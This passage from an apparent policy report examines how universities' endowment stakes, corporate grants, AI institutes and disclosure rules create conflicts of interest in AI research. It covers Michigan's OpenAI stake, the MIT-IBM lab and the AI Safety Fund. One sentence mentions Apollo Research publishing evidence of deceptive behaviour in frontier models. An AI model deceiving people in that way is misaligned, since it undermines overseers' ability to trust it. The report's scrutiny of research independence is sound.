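In October 2001, the Association of American Universities recommended that universities always disclose institutional conflicts, manage most of them, and prohibit an activity when necessary to protect the public or the university. It said a review group, possibly including outsiders, should assess each case and could recommend stopping the research, reducing the university's stake, strengthening the separation between investment offices and researchers, or appointing someone to monitor the work. The association's task force thought universities should avoid some arrangements altogether, such as taking shares in a company with which they intend to keep doing research.

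Endowments received much less attention. The task force considered firewalls vital but thought endowment holdings "of less immediate concern" than shares in companies formed from campus inventions. It also advised review groups to be warier of shares that are hard to sell, because a university's own research can do more to change their value. When Michigan bought into OpenAI, its stake was both an endowment holding and hard to sell, so the first view suggests less concern about it and the second suggests more. The warning about hard-to-sell shares was probably meant for small start-ups, whose future can depend on one campus trial, and OpenAI has long been too large for that.

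By 2008 many medical schools had still not acted on earlier advice. In the survey cited by the Institute of Medicine, only 38 per cent of respondents had a policy on the institution's own financial interests, and another 37 per cent were writing one. The Association of American Medical Colleges and the Association of American Universities therefore issued a joint report calling for separate decisions on research and finance, consistent rules across the institution, and a standing committee on institutional conflicts. For research on human subjects, it recommended a "rebuttable presumption" against doing the study at a university with a conflict, meaning that the university should refuse unless someone makes a compelling case for an exception.

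The Institute of Medicine's committee, reporting in 2009, was more concerned about who would decide how to handle an institution's conflicts. It reasoned that no one inside an institution is entirely free of them, and it preferred the governing board, which is further from daily pressures and can see confidential financial information. It recommended that the board form a committee of people with no relevant conflicts, including at least one qualified outsider, and that this committee publish an annual report. The Institute's committee also asked the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, to require universities to report institutional conflicts and what they had done about them. The federal rules changed in 2011 but still covered only individuals.

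A governing board is not an ideal judge of endowment holdings either, because it is responsible for the endowment's returns and its members are often investors or executives with holdings of their own. The outside member and the public report would do more to offset these conflicts than any other part of the proposal.

### Three university policies

No federal rule sets a standard for institutional conflicts of interest, so universities write their own policies. The January 2020 version of Stanford's policy covers only research on human subjects. The University of Minnesota's policy, revised in October 2025, covers research, teaching and outreach. Michigan's covers all organised research, including social science.

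| | Stanford | Minnesota | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Human subjects studies that need approval by an ethics panel | All research | All research |
| University interests that can prompt a review | Shares and royalties from licences, and some gifts of shares | Licence payments above $100,000, startup shares, gifts and purchases of $50,000 or more, company-sponsored research | Licence payments of $100,000 or more, shares in some sponsors and licensees, gifts above $1 million over five years |
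| Endowment holdings | No review, because outside managers choose them | No review, for the same reason | Exempt |
| Who decides | Provost | Review panel, with the regents in serious cases | President |

When a Stanford researcher proposes a trial of a device that a company makes under a Stanford licence, the licensing office checks its records to see whether the university holds shares in the company. If it does, Stanford passes the shares to an independent third party, which normally is not allowed to sell them and does not tell the university whether it has sold them. The university cannot have the proceeds until ten years after it publishes the results or the trial ends, though the arrangement stops early if a US regulator approves the product. Stanford considers that this eliminates the conflict. The university still gains if the product succeeds, but the money would usually arrive after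 the current president has left.

Each year, under the University of Minnesota's *Reviewing and Managing Institutional Conflicts of Interest*, the conflict of interest office collects lists of licence payments, startup shares, donors, suppliers and research sponsors from the offices that hold them. The Institute of Medicine had pointed out that no one person at a large university knows about all its financial interests, and the lists address this problem. Staff pass risky cases to a small executive panel, which can clear them or send them to a full panel of faculty, other staff and members of the public. The full panel can require a management plan and check each year that people are following it.

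The University of Minnesota's *Institutional Conflict of Interest* recognises a possible conflict when the university holds investments in a company that also does business with it. For example, the definition would apply if Minnesota's endowment owned Microsoft shares and the university bought Microsoft software. But the procedure treats the use of outside asset managers as enough to "adequately minimize the risk". The investments office must also consult the panel before it votes the university's shares.

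The University of Michigan's rules are the most relevant because it has a stake in OpenAI. Its *Policy for Institutional Conflicts of Interest in Research* covers direct investments in private companies that sponsor research at the university. OpenAI has sponsored research there. DBusiness' *University of Michigan Partners with OpenAI to Advance Research Projects* reported that the company would provide research funding and computing power under its $50 million NextGenAI programme and run joint research projects with the university. Michigan's stake seems to be the kind of investment the policy covers, but another clause exempts investments by the university's Investment Office, except for a fund for the university's own start-ups.

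The start-up investments receive much closer attention. In May 2026, the month the OpenAI exhibit became public, Arthur Lupia, Michigan's vice president for research, asked the regents to authorise investment agreements with Geminus.ai, an AI spinout in which a faculty member had an interest (Lupia, 2026, *Regental Action Under the State of Michigan Conflict of Interest Statute*). State law requires disclosure of such an interest, and the request described the faculty member's role. The policy that governs the university's own conflicts does not cover its stake in OpenAI.

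### Would the policies catch a safety study?

Suppose a team at each university tests whether a chatbot will help a user plan a cyberattack, and the university's endowment owns part of the chatbot's maker. The team sends the model thousands of prompts and scores the answers by computer, much as Jiang and colleagues did in their study of sycophancy. The study has no human participants, so Stanford's policy does not apply. Minnesota's policy covers the research, but the annual lists do not include endowment holdings. Michigan's policy also covers the research but exempts the stake. The endowment's shares would not trigger committee review under any of the three policies.

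If the team instead recruits teenagers to find out whether the chatbot makes them lonelier, an ethics panel would probably have to approve the study, and Stanford's policy would apply. The policy would still require nothing for shares held through outside funds, but a department chair's own shares could prompt a review. Stanford treats a holding of $25,000 in a listed company as significant when the company sponsors the research or controls the product under study. So a chair with $30,000 of Alphabet shares might have to step aside from a study of Gemini, even if the endowment's much larger interest in Alphabet had no effect on the study.

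The policies work better when the company is a spinout. Minnesota would find the shares in its annual search, and its presumption against doing the study there would apply if the study tested an invention the university had licensed and exposed people to more than minimal risk. Stanford would lock up its shares if the study involved human subjects. Michigan would review a research agreement with a company that held a licence to the technology under study.

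A company that the endowment rules leave out can still be covered because of payments between it and the university. Minnesota would list an AI company that sold the university $50,000 of software or sponsored a project. Michigan would flag in its disclosure system a company that gave the university more than $1 million in five years. But Michigan's procedure alerts the committee when someone proposes a research agreement with a flagged company. A team that tests a public chatbot on its own initiative signs no such agreement, so the committee might never hear of the study. Independent tests of this kind are the ones outsiders most want universities to do.

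There are good reasons to exempt most endowment holdings. A broad index fund owns nearly every large technology company, and a committee that reviewed every study of a Microsoft or Google product would have to read much of the university's computer science research. Review would also tell researchers about stakes they did not know about, which could make them more cautious, though this argument is weaker for stakes the press has already reported. A university could limit the work by reviewing only direct investments and holdings above, say, 1 per cent of the endowment. At Harvard, that threshold would have included SpaceX in September 2026 but not Nvidia. At Michigan, it would include OpenAI on any plausible valuation.

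### Recusal, outside review and moving the study

Recusal means that a person with a conflict takes no part in the decisions it could affect. At Stanford, a leader with a conflict gives up authority over the project and over the researcher's salary, promotion, space and students. The university tells the leader's superior, colleagues and the affected faculty, and someone without the conflict oversees the arrangement. This works for a dean who owns shares, provided another official can make the decisions. It is much less useful when the university is the shareholder, because everyone who could take over also works for it. At Minnesota, a panel of two regents, the chief auditor, a faculty leader and a member of the public handles the president's conflicts, but most of them also have ties to the university.

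Outside review brings in people whose employer has no stake. The 2008 joint report suggested that an ethics board at another institution could review a study, and Michigan's committee must include one member from another educational institution and one from the community. For an AI evaluation, outsiders would be most useful before testing starts, when the team chooses the models, the questions and the scoring rules. Reviewers who see only the finished paper cannot tell which tests the team considered and dropped.

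The Association of American Universities proposed a monitoring process for research that could affect a university's finances. During a study, an outside monitor could hold the scoring rules, receive the raw results at the same time as the research team, and ask about any change of plan. This would cost money and slow the work, so it makes sense for studies that regulators will rely on but not for routine papers.

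Moving the study to another institution removes the conflict if the new institution has no stake. In medicine this can be difficult because patients, equipment and expertise may be in one place, and Minnesota asks whether its staff and facilities are uniquely suited to a study before allowing an exception. A chatbot can be tested over the internet without patients or a hospital, but many universities own shares in the same AI companies. Moving a study of Grok from Harvard to the University of California would have taken it from one large SpaceX shareholder to another. A small college might own no such shares, but its staff might lack the computing power and experience to do the study well.

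## Company-funded AI institutes, grants and computing power

A firewall around the investment office does not affect money that companies pay directly to laboratories. The influence a company gains from that money depends mainly on the terms: who chooses the projects, who owns the results, whether the company can read papers before publication or delay them, and what happens when the funding ends.

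### What each kind of payment buys

Company money usually reaches a campus in one of six forms. The table gives the usual terms, though individual contracts vary a good deal.

| Form | Who picks the projects | Who owns the results | Company review before publication | When the money ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | University, within the donor's stated purpose | University or researcher | None | Company may give again |
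| Sponsored research agreement | Company and researcher agree on a plan | Usually the university, with a licence option for the company | Usually 30 to 60 days | A new contract is needed |
| Named institute | Director or joint committee | Varies, sometimes shared | Varies | Many posts are at risk together |
| Membership programme | University | University | Usually none, but members see results early | Members renew each year |
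| Fellowship | Company picks the student | University or student | Usually none | Support stops after a year or more |
| Computing credits | Company approves applications, or the university shares out the credits | Researcher or university | Usually none, but the company's terms of use apply | Credits expire |

Companies often give computer science professors gifts with no contract defining the work. The professor owes them nothing, but knows they may give again next year if they like the work. Private donors can also have company ties. USC's *Who's Shaping Tomorrow's AI Ethics* (2025) cites a $50 million gift from Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings to Bowdoin College for research and teaching on AI ethics. Hastings joined the board of Anthropic about two months after the college announced the gift. A college that checks a donor's interests only when it accepts the money would miss such a change.

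In a sponsored research agreement, the researcher and the company write a plan with a budget, and the university's contracts office negotiates the rest. The university normally keeps the patents, and the company gets the first chance to license them. The company also receives each manuscript before submission and can ask the researchers to remove its confidential information or wait for a patent filing. Without a fixed time limit, the company could hold up an unwelcome paper by repeatedly asking for changes. Even a 60-day wait can make an AI paper miss a conference deadline and appear several months later.

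An institute named after a corporate sponsor combines many projects under one director, so losing the sponsor can threaten all of them. The shared name also links the reputations of the company and the institute, which gives both a reason to avoid public disagreement. In a membership programme, a research centre charges perhaps a dozen companies an annual fee for meetings, early news of results and contact with students they might hire. Because its funding is spread across these companies, the centre can risk displeasing one of them.

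A company fellowship pays a doctoral student's fees and living costs, and often includes a mentor or an internship at the company. Students can usually publish freely, but those who hope for a job there have a reason to choose topics the company likes. This incentive would exist even without the fellowship, because AI companies hire many graduates.

Computing credits are prepaid use of a company's service. They cost the company less than their list price because the computers already exist. They encourage researchers to build their experiments around the company's models, and when the credits expire, the laboratory must pay for the service or rewrite its software. The company's terms of use may also restrict what researchers do with a model, which matters most to those testing it for dangers.

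### MIT and IBM

In September 2017, IBM and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, for which IBM would pay $240 million over ten years. Inside Philanthropy's *Big Names, Big Funding* reported that leaders from both sides would co-chair the lab. According to the technology news site CIOL, MIT and IBM would jointly own the intellectual property, and IBM would have an option to use it. Axios (2017) described the money as a donation, but donors do not normally receive such rights.

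More than 100 scientists from the two organisations were to work on AI methods, new computing hardware, uses in particular industries, and the effects of AI on society. The budget comes to about $24 million a year, or at most $240,000 per scientist. Both partners hoped to publish the research and contribute to open-source software. IBM has little reason to object to a paper on algorithms, and joint ownership is a reasonable exchange for its money and staff. The arrangement is harder to defend for research on AI's social effects, because a company that sells AI helps run the lab that studies them.

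The lab also encourages faculty and students to form companies from their discoveries, so MIT could end up with shares in spinouts as well as income from IBM. Under the original terms, the funding ends in 2027. Unless the partners have already extended it, the lab's researchers are now working while IBM decides whether to continue the funding.

### Facebook and the Technical University of Munich

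Facebook, now Meta, announced in January 2019 that it would help create an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich. *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute* (Quiñonero Candela, 2019) put the initial funding at $7.5 million over five years. The institute would choose its research questions with an advisory board from universities, civil society and industry, and would look for other funders. Christoph Lütge, a professor of business ethics at the university, would lead it.

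The university called the money a gift, and when the institute opened that October, AIwire's *TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Officially Opened* (2019) described a €6.5 million donation without conditions. However, Facebook's announcement had offered "an industry perspective on academic research proposals" to make the proposals more practical. Such comments are much weaker than a veto, but they would come while researchers are still deciding what to study. Researchers who depend on one sponsor for about €1.3 million a year may find its advice difficult to ignore.

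In July 2019, Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked the state government whether it knew what the contract contained. The science ministry replied that it did not have the exact text. Relying on what the university had told it, the ministry said that any influence by Facebook was excluded, and it cited the university's codes of conduct for fundraising and research (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019*, 2019). The ministry may well have been right, but its assurance added nothing to the university's own, and Osgyan could have checked it if the contract had been published.

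The planned five years of funding ended around the beginning of 2024.

### OpenAI's NextGenAI consortium

OpenAI offered smaller sums to more institutions. In *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025), it committed $50 million in research grants, computing funds and model access for 15 partners, including Harvard, MIT, Oxford, Michigan and the Boston Public Library. An equal split would give each partner about $3.3 million, too little to make a large university dependent but enough to matter to a department. In the announcement, OpenAI gave no end date and did not explain who would choose the projects or whether it could review papers.

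Michigan published more about its part. According to the University of Michigan's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research*, OpenAI would provide credits for its own models, grants for faculty, and money the university could spend on computing power from any provider. The computing money is the least restrictive of the three, because a researcher could use it to study a competitor's model. Michael Wellman, the computer scientist who leads the partnership at Michigan, said it would let the university show the breadth of its work, including on AI's "societal implications".

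Michigan also owns part of OpenAI, so the university's president would have to consider both the stake and the grants before entering a dispute with the company.

Most of the projects that OpenAI described were about applying AI, for example in diagnosing rare diseases, digitising old texts and teaching students to work with chatbots. One project at Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital concerned aligning AI with human values in medical decisions. A company that sells AI would naturally choose examples like these, so they are weak evidence of what researchers have since done with the money.

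### Joan Donovan and Harvard

The sociologist Joan Donovan, who studies online misinformation, has accused Harvard of closing her research project to protect donors connected to Meta. Harvard denies this. Her lawyers set out the accusation in Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Evidence of Meta (formerly Facebook) influencing Harvard University's Kennedy School* (2023), which they sent to Harvard's president and the US education secretary.

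Donovan joined the Kennedy School, Harvard's school of government, in December 2018 and led its Technology and Social Change project. Her lawyers say she never took money or data from technology companies. In October 2021, she began work on a public archive of internal Facebook documents that former employee Frances Haugen had leaked. Later that month, she discussed the documents with the Dean's Council, a fundraising body for the school. She says a member of the council, Facebook's former communications chief Elliot Schrage, dominated the discussion and disputed her interpretation of the documents.

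On 7 December 2021, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, committed $500 million to Harvard for a university-wide AI centre. Donovan alleges that the school then increasingly blocked her work. In August 2022, according to the disclosure, the dean, Douglas Elmendorf, froze her hiring and fundraising and told her she did not have academic freedom. The project closed on 31 August 2023, although her lawyers say the school had agreed to employ her until the end of 2024.

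Donovan's lawyers also point to personal ties. Elmendorf had been an undergraduate adviser to Sheryl Sandberg, later Facebook's chief operating officer, and attended her wedding in 2022. In a January 2023 email, he wrote that donors should hear "a consistent and accurate explanation" of what was happening to Donovan's project. The email suggests that he cared what donors heard, but nothing in it indicates that a donor had asked him to act.

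Montgomery (2023), in *Misinformation Expert Joan Donovan Calls for Investigation Into HKS*, reported the school's response in Harvard's student newspaper. A spokesperson called the claims of unfair treatment and donor interference false. The school requires a faculty member to lead every research project, and Donovan was staff, not faculty. The spokesperson said the school had tried and failed to find a professor to take over, and had given the project more than a year to wind down. Most of the team stayed on in new jobs. Donovan replied that nobody had told her about the rule when she was hired and that Harvard routinely made exceptions, including for her.

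None of the $500 million went to the Kennedy School, which makes the proposed motive less plausible, though a dean might still want to please a major donor to the wider university. Latanya Sweeney, the Harvard professor who says she led the Facebook archive from the start, denied that Meta had influenced it. Her team let Meta suggest security and privacy redactions before publication, but decided which to accept. In 2024, eleven former members of Donovan's project told The Chronicle of Higher Education that they had seen no evidence of pressure from Meta.

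On the public evidence, the allegation is unproven, and testimony from her former team counts against it. The dispute still showed how little protection a research employee may have. Elmendorf told Montgomery that faculty members make the final decisions about which projects to pursue and when to publish. Many researchers at AI institutes are staff or postdoctoral fellows on temporary contracts. If a dean closed one of their projects to please a donor, the terms of the donor's gift would not protect them, because the donor may not have funded that project.

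### How funding can shape a field without interference

A company can change what a field produces by funding researchers who already study questions it finds useful. Those researchers can then hire more people and publish more, without the company asking anyone to alter a result. Philosophers of science call this industrial selection.

Suppose two equally careful and honest groups of academics study harm from chatbots, and each publishes ten papers a year. Group A studies criminals who trick a chatbot into helping them. These problems often have technical solutions, so eight of its papers conclude that companies can control the harm with better safeguards. Group B studies products designed to keep lonely people talking, where the harm comes partly from how the company makes money, and only two of its papers reach the same conclusion.

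Suppose a company gives one research group enough money to double its staff. Another group in the same department later loses half its staff, because students prefer the group that can pay them and the department hires in the busier subject.

| | Group A's papers | Group B's papers | Papers concluding that safeguards are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grant | 10 | 10 | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Group A doubles | 20 | 10 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
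| Group B also shrinks by half | 20 | 5 | 17 of 25 (68%) |

An official who reads everything published each year would see the share of reassuring papers rise from half to about two-thirds, although neither group has changed its views. Group A still reaches the reassuring conclusion 80 per cent of the time and Group B 20 per cent. An investigator who compared Group A's papers before and after the grant would correctly find that the money had not affected its results. An investigator who compared funded with unfunded papers would find a large difference and might wrongly conclude that the company had influenced the researchers.

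The example exaggerates the effect by treating the two groups' papers as answers to one question. A careful official would count the two harms separately and notice that one had received less study. The ten extra papers from Group A are also useful, and the company may have funded them simply because its engineers understood the problem. Cutting that grant would not help Group B, which needs a public agency or charity to pay for its work. Such a funder can remove most of the effect if it responds to the imbalance. Companies also sometimes pay for research on uncomfortable subjects, as OpenAI did with its grants for research on teenagers.

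Studies that try to measure how strongly selection has shaped AI research have to separate its effect from changes in researchers' own judgement. Selection also limits what rules on honesty can achieve, since everyone in the example already follows them.

### What the professors' association recommends

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), which represents US academics, published the most detailed advice on these contracts in its *Recommended Principles to Guide Academy-Industry Relationships* (2014). It contains 56 principles, with model wording that faculty can put into handbooks and union agreements. Universities don't have to adopt the principles.

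The AAUP would let a sponsor delay a paper by at most 30 to 60 days, and only to remove the sponsor's confidential information or protect an invention. The sponsor may suggest other changes, but the authors must be free to refuse them, and the contract should forbid the company from making them revise or suppress their work. Researchers should also have access to all of a study's data, so that a sponsor cannot show them only the convenient part.

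Thirteen of the principles concern strategic corporate alliances, which are large agreements, usually lasting several years, between a company and a university or one of its departments. An early example was the University of California, Berkeley's 1998 agreement with Novartis. The company agreed to pay $25 million over five years to the department of plant and microbial biology, and it received two of the five seats on the committee that distributed the research money. For alliances of this kind, the main recommendations are:

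- **Approval:** The faculty senate, the elected body that represents academic staff, reviews an early draft and votes before the university signs.
- **Control:** Academics hold a majority on the governing body, including some from departments that will not benefit.
- **Choice of projects:** University members hold a majority on the selection committee, independent experts review the proposals, and applicants can see the criteria.
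- **Competitors:** The contract does not stop researchers from working with the sponsor's rivals.
- **Termination:** A sponsor that can leave early gives at least three months' notice and keeps paying salaries and research costs during that time.
- **Oversight:** Faculty members with no part in the alliance review it every year.
- **Publicity:** The university publishes the signed contract, leaving out only genuine trade secrets.

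Not all of the AI arrangements fit this advice. The MIT and IBM lab has a co-chair from each institution, so control appears to be shared equally unless MIT has a majority on the bodies below them. IBM could fairly reply that it deserves an equal say because it supplies scientists as well as money. The Munich institute had an academic director, but months after the announcement the state government still did not have the contract. OpenAI's announcement did not include enough detail to tell whether NextGenAI met the standards on project selection or publication.

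Higher Ed Dive reported that the Association of American Universities and the Association of University Technology Managers criticised the AAUP's recommendations on managing intellectual property. The AAUP wanted faculty to have more control over their inventions, but a university can negotiate a licence more easily when it owns the patent. Stricter contracts might also send companies to less demanding universities, although that risk would be smaller if several leading universities adopted the same terms.

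For AI research, the greatest weakness in the rules is that a company can let a contract expire without breaking any of them. Three months' notice protects a laboratory from a company's sudden exit, but a doctorate takes four or five years. Computing credits create another gap, because the AAUP wrote its principles for contracts that a university negotiates, and a researcher may accept a company's terms for credits by clicking a button.

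The company also controls an alliance's general subject, even when projects within the alliance are selected independently. In the example of the two groups, an academic committee could choose all of Group A's projects fairly, and Group B would still have no money.

### Pooled funds

A pooled fund collects money from several donors and gives it to researchers through one body. With many donors, a researcher who upsets one of them loses less funding. If the body awarding the grants is independent of the donors, no company can reward or punish a particular laboratory. Researchers get both protections only if the donors commit the money in advance and do not choose the recipients.

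The Health Effects Institute in Boston, an air pollution research organization founded in 1980, receives roughly equal funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. An independent scientific committee oversees the research. The government and the carmakers often want different answers, so each has a reason to object if the other gains too much influence.

The closest equivalent for AI is the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum started in October 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. The four companies and several philanthropic donors committed more than $10 million to the fund. Some of the philanthropists also have ties to AI companies. Eric Schmidt, whose organisation Schmidt Sciences is a donor, used to run Google, and Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic.

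At first, the fund was partly independent. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) said that the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, would administer it with help from an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with experience of awarding grants. The company experts know which tests would be technically useful, but including them also let the industry influence the choice of research on its own products, even though Meridian administered the grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* then described the fund as independently administered.

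The AI Safety Fund no longer has an outside administrator. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The companies' own association now distributes their money. Nothing suggests that the donors wanted this change, but they could have appointed another outside administrator.

In December 2025, the Forum announced more than $5 million for 11 grantees, an average of about $450,000 each. Four were universities: the California Institute of Technology, Morgan State, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of Toronto. The Illinois project evaluates the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mentions more than 100 proposals and "a rigorous review process" but does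 not name the reviewers. The calls for proposals went out in late 2024, when Meridian still managed the fund, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the selection each manager oversaw.

One grant went to Apollo Research, a London organisation that had published evidence of deceptive behaviour in models made by three of the four founding companies. This is somewhat reassuring, because a fund that wanted to avoid embarrassing its donors would probably not have chosen it. But the calls for proposals were narrow, covering biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents, and synthetic content such as faked images. Companies and the public both want to prevent an AI-assisted attack, so these are easy subjects for the industry to support. Research on whether companies release models too quickly, or whether governments should restrict them, would fit the calls less well.

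The remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects on urgent problems in safety and security. Since the fund is spending what it has left, grantees have less reason to please it in the hope of a second award, though they may still want grants, jobs or model access from the companies behind it. For the fund to match its description as an independent pool, the donors would need to let a body they do not control choose both the subjects and the winners, and to publish the reviewers' names. These changes would require no more money from the companies, except to cover the administrator's costs.

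## What has to be disclosed, and to whom

Most of what the public knows about universities' ties to AI companies comes from voluntary announcements, news reports or a court exhibit. Compulsory disclosure covers much less. Different rules apply to investors, researchers and people who publish papers, and the information ends up in different places. A stock market regulator publishes it online, while a university's conflict of interest office usually keeps it on file.

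### Quarterly filings of listed shares

Congress created the 13F filing in 1975 so that the public could see what large investors owned. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, anyone who manages at least $100 million of shares traded on US exchanges must file one with the SEC. The rule covers state universities as well as private ones, because government bodies count as managers, and it also covers foreign investors who deal in the United States. The filing lists each company's name, the number of shares held and their market value on the last day of the quarter, and is due 45 days later.

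Harvard's filing for 30 September 2026 came out on 13 November, when its figures were six weeks old. Blonigen reported 18 holdings worth just over $3.9 billion, which is about 7 per cent of the $57 billion the endowment held in June 2025 and a little under 6 per cent of its value a year later. The rest was in private equity, hedge funds and other assets outside the rule. One of the largest entries was a $440 million stake in a gold fund. Exchange-traded funds are listed by name without the companies they hold, so a fund of technology shares would also appear as a single entry. Ordinary mutual funds are not listed.

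The filings omit private companies and a university's interests in venture funds, because neither trades on an exchange. If a company in a fund's portfolio goes public, the fund's manager reports the shares, together with everything else the manager controls. The duty to file falls on whoever has the power to buy and sell the shares, so when an outside manager picks listed shares for a university, the manager reports those too. Someone who found Alphabet in such a manager's filing could not tell whether the money came from Stanford or from a pension fund.

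New filers also get extra time, because their first filing covers the December quarter of the year in which they reach $100 million. An endowment that first crossed that line in June 2026, when SpaceX listed, does not have to file until 16 February 2027. That is also the deadline for all filings on holdings at 31 December 2026, the first filings that can show Anthropic shares. An investor can also ask the SEC to keep a holding confidential, in which case it ticks a box on the public form to show that something is missing.

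The companies' own filings are little help in finding university investments. A company that lists in the United States has to name the owners of more than 5 per cent of its shares. Lorin put SpaceX's value above $1.8 trillion in August, so a university would have needed a stake of about $90 billion to be named, more than Harvard's endowment.

### Public records at state universities

State public-records laws let anyone ask a public body for its documents. They generally cover state universities such as Michigan and California but not private ones such as Harvard, Stanford and MIT, which can decline to name their venture funds.

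Even state universities can often keep investment records private. Under Michigan's *Confidential Research and Investment Information Act* (1994), a university may withhold confidential records about its investments if their release might do significant competitive harm. The Act's examples include lists of co-investors and how much each invested. The exhibit in *Musk v. Altman* that listed the University of Michigan's $20 million investment alongside Khosla Ventures' $50 million contained this kind of information.

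The exemption, which the legislature added in 2004, requires the university to publish a report at least once a year. The report must name each "portfolio company" in which the university invested during the period, and give the total invested and the rate of return. It does not have to give the amount for each company. The report should name a direct investment such as OpenAI, but only for the year of the purchase, so a reader in 2026 would have to know to look for an old report.

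For money in venture funds, what the report must list depends on what counts as a portfolio company. The Act defines this as any entity in which someone has made or considered an investment on the university's behalf. If that means the fund itself, the report can list funds and leave out the start-ups they own. *Wolverine State Claws Away at Preventing Disclosure*, in the trade publication Buyouts, described the new law this way, with fund names and combined figures left open to the public. It also described the law as banning the release of anything more, but the Act only permits a university to refuse to release it.

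Buyouts traces the exemption to the University of Michigan's release of the value and returns of each of its 122 partnerships with venture capital and buyout firms. Sequoia Capital, a leading Silicon Valley venture firm, then shut the university out of a new fund and asked it to sell its stakes in earlier ones. The university persuaded legislators to change the law, and the state's press association accepted the change once the bill required disclosure of fund names and overall performance. The university had a real reason for wanting secrecy, but it is a public institution, and it told its own state less in order to keep its access to private funds.

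The University of Michigan still publishes more than private universities do, but little of it identifies companies. Its monthly report to its regents puts all its venture capital on one line, valued at $8.4 billion on 31 May 2026, or 35 per cent of a $23.8 billion portfolio. If that line includes an OpenAI stake worth about $2 billion, one company makes up almost a quarter of the university's venture capital.

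The regents receive separate notices of new commitments to managers they have already approved. The University of Michigan's *Absolute Return and Alternative Assets Commitments* (2024) lists $10 million for a "direct investment" sponsored by MaC Venture Capital, a firm that backs young technology companies, but does not name the company receiving the investment. It also reports a purchase of fund interests made two years earlier, in May 2022, and a commitment of up to $100 million to an investment sponsored by Related Companies, the property group whose data centre business later joined OpenAI's project outside Ann Arbor. The notice does not link that money to the data centre, and a reader in 2024 would have had no reason to look for a link.

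Requesting documents can reveal more. The list of venture fund investments that Mathews obtained in 2023 included the amounts as well as the names, although the Act would probably have let the university withhold some of this information.

### Tax returns

Private universities file a public federal tax return, Form 990, each year. It gives the endowment's opening and closing values, the year's gains and spending, and totals for broad types of investment, but it does not list individual shareholdings. Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, file a different return that includes a schedule of their holdings. The public can therefore learn more from tax returns about the shares a small family foundation owns than about those Harvard owns. Most state universities do not file Form 990, but the separate foundations that raise money for them do.

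### What researchers tell their employers

Federal rules on researchers' finances apply when the government pays for the research. The strictest of the main rules covers research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health. Since a revision in 2011, researchers have had to tell their university when their shares in a listed company and its payments to them over the previous 12 months together exceed $5,000. The total includes the interests of a spouse and dependent children. For a private company, the threshold for payments is also $5,000, but researchers must disclose any shares. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of US academic computer science, has long used a threshold of $10,000.

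Suppose a professor has $4,000 of Alphabet shares and earned $1,500 last year for advising Google. The professor would have to report the $5,500 total on a health grant but not on a science foundation grant. A former OpenAI employee who kept a single share would have to report it under the health rule. A colleague with $200,000 in an index fund might own $12,000 of Microsoft through it without having to report it, because the health rule excludes mutual funds and retirement accounts if the researcher does not control what they buy. Universities give much the same reason for leaving out endowments run by outside managers.

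Researchers report their financial interests to the university, which decides whether any of them could significantly affect the funded work. If so, it draws up a plan to manage the conflict. Under the health rule, the university must also report the conflict to the funder and, if it involves a senior researcher on the project, to members of the public who ask. The university has to tell the science foundation only about conflicts it cannot manage, so in most computer science departments the information does not leave the university. Neither rule requires disclosure of the university's own investments, and salary from the university does not count as a financial interest.

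A researcher with no federal grant falls outside these rules, although universities commonly apply their own policies to all research. State law can also apply. University of Michigan guidance lists the state's 1968 conflict of interest statute among the rules that bind its staff. Under that statute, the regents vote in public on university contracts with an employee's company, which makes some ties unusually visible. In June 2025, for example, the University of Michigan (2025) published a request to approve a contract with Initium AI and named the professor Rada Mihalcea as a co-founder and shareholder of the company.

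Public votes do not guarantee much scrutiny. The State News (2025), the student newspaper at Michigan State University, examined more than 300 such agreements from a ten-year period, covering at least $24 million in contracts. The university's board had approved every one. Staff may have weeded out bad proposals beforehand, but the board's records show no case in which declaring an interest changed the outcome.

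### Journals and conferences

A competing-interest statement is the disclosure readers are most likely to see, because it comes with the paper. Journals differ on how far back authors have to look. *Nature* asks about the previous three years, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) about four and *Science* about five. An author who stopped consulting for OpenAI three and a half years ago would have to declare the work at PNAS and *Science* but not at *Nature*.

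The journals also differ on what counts as a competing interest. *Nature* does not include holdings in diversified mutual funds. *Science* asks authors to disclose personal beliefs, including political or religious ones, that might interfere with an unbiased publication process. Neither policy mentions travel support, according to the philosopher Patrick Lin, who compared them during a debate about disclosure in philosophy.

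Much AI research appears at conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, requires authors to declare a paper's funding and related financial ties from the previous 36 months. ICML and ICLR, the other leading machine learning conferences, have focused more on conflicts between authors and reviewers. They collect authors' employers and recent collaborators so that organisers don't send papers to the authors' colleagues or collaborators for review, but readers don't learn about financial ties from this process. Many papers also go online before a journal or conference accepts them, and preprint sites may not require a disclosure statement.

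None of these rules clearly requires authors to declare what their employer's endowment owns. *Nature* comes closest, because its list of competing interests includes employment by an organisation that may gain or lose financially from the publication. Read literally, that could include a university with a large stake in OpenAI, but authors and editors do not seem to read it that way, and the phrase was surely written with companies in mind. *Nature* does ask about patents held by an author's institution, so a Michigan author might have to declare a university patent worth a few thousand dollars but could leave out a stake that may be worth $2 billion.

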